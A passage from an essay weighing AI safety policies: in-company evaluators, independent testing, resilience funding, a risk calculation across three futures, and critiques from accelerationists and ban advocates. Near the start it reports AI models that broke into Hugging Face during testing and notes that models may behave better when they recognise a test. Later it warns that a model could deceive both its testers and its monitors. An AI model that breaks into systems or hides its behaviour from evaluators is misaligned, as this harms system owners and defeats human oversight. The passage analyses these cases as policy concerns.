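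Testing before release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Amodei's September plan and his later outline for a law therefore include evaluators inside the companies, and such evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. Unlike aircraft, models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

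Aviation also shows why the testers' independence matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A body that depends on AI companies for money and expertise could likewise trust them too much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such design choices will decide whether such a regulator works. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could set a good example, but it couldn't stop another company from selling a dangerous model.

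Huamani reports that Elon Musk would let competitors examine each new model for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have a reason to find faults. Competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults.

### Defences and institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on how fast AI's abilities grow. They consider AI transformative, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology and so limit how quickly it has effects. They want to reform institutions and use many defences against AI's risks. They call resilience, which Wildavsky also favoured, the most neglected of these defences.

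Kapoor and colleagues criticise both sides. They think many AI executives wrongly expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and so focus on slowing AI down. Other critics treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, when some people predict that AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, these critics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but ask how to make trials faster. They also accept that slower change can provide useful time.

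Their view develops Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that AI still has limits, citing expert reviewers' rejection of the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. They acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check. These tasks include much of programming, so AI could speed up its own development considerably before it can do every part of a researcher's job.

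Companies can also adopt AI faster than anyone builds defences. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that this is already happening in America's critical infrastructure. A slow-moving institution protects people only while it keeps its checks, and competition may push it to drop them. An electricity company that replaces its control-room staff with AI could come to depend on AI as much as a hospital without radiologists would.

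Funding for resilience is growing. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But the foundation controls OpenAI, so it has an interest in defences that let AI development continue. Better defences may also encourage developers to take more risks. Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied drug approvals, argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars drove less carefully. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than he did, so better defences would probably still be worth having.

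### Three possible futures

The value of each proposal depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

| Proposal | AI is an ordinary technology | Harms are serious but recoverable | One failure is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential development | Useful anyway, since people want clean air and secure computers | Works well if the defences arrive first | Blocks some known routes to disaster but may miss an unforeseen one |
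| Conditional commitments | Cheap, because triggers rarely apply | Useful, since companies can correct a bad threshold after an accident | Weak unless somebody else can enforce the stop |
| Outside testing | A short delay, and an extra cost for newcomers | Works well, as accidents improve the tests | Reduces the risk, but one missed model is enough |
| Resilience | Helps people get the benefits sooner | Works well if societies build it in time | May prevent the failure but cannot repair it |

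A rough calculation shows how much the last column differs from the others. Suppose developers plan to release 20 models, and each has a 5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a disaster. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. If outside tests catch 90% of the dangerous models, the chance falls to 9.5%. If defences also stop half the remaining disasters, it falls to 4.9%. Many people would accept that risk of a recoverable disaster, such as a week without electricity, in exchange for 20 useful models. For human extinction, a 4.9% chance would mean about 390 million expected deaths.

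The calculation also assumes that tests and defences fail independently. A model that can deceive its testers might also deceive the people who monitor it afterwards, so monitoring would add little protection. Air filters and offline backups are less vulnerable to this, because they don't depend on anyone judging the model correctly.

### Objections from both ends

Neither side accepts these compromises. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with a text from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper favors pragmatic regulation and criticizes both sides for treating the future of AI as predetermined. This criticism seems unfair to the institute, which wants an "off switch" because it thinks people can still choose.

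Accelerationists see such combined policies as the start of permanent control. An agency that can block a model for four reasons may later be given a fifth, and Hassabis intends his voluntary review to become compulsory. Even Buterin's scheme, which he designed to avoid concentrating power, would let any one of three international bodies halt most of the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign. A body could use that veto to demand something unrelated to safety. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent this, but then a halt would require two bodies to refuse.

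Buterin shares the underlying fear. He rejects a scenario Bostrom described in 2019, in which everybody wears a device that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to check. His own scheme would not apply to laptops. Narrow powers and expiry dates would reduce the danger of permanent control. American regulators relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA once the evidence improved, but accelerationists can reasonably doubt that governments would give up control over AI as readily, since AI has far more military and political value.

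Advocates of a ban expect the safeguards to fail when people first need them. Anthropic gave good evidence for this view when it dropped its commitment to pause, partly because of competition, before reaching the capability levels where it expected safeguards to be hardest to provide. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even the standards Anthropic sets for others "still woefully inadequate", and objects that the company speeds up the race while trying to improve it. Buterin argued in 2023 that each generation of technology tends to fix the problems of the last, as with smog and acid rain. But people lived with those problems for years while they worked on solutions, which they could not do after a failure that allowed no recovery.

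If a single hidden project could cause extinction, a ban would also have to work the first time, so it would have to be very strict. But a stricter ban needs more governments to agree to it and keep enforcing it, and so far governments have not agreed to even a modest slowdown.
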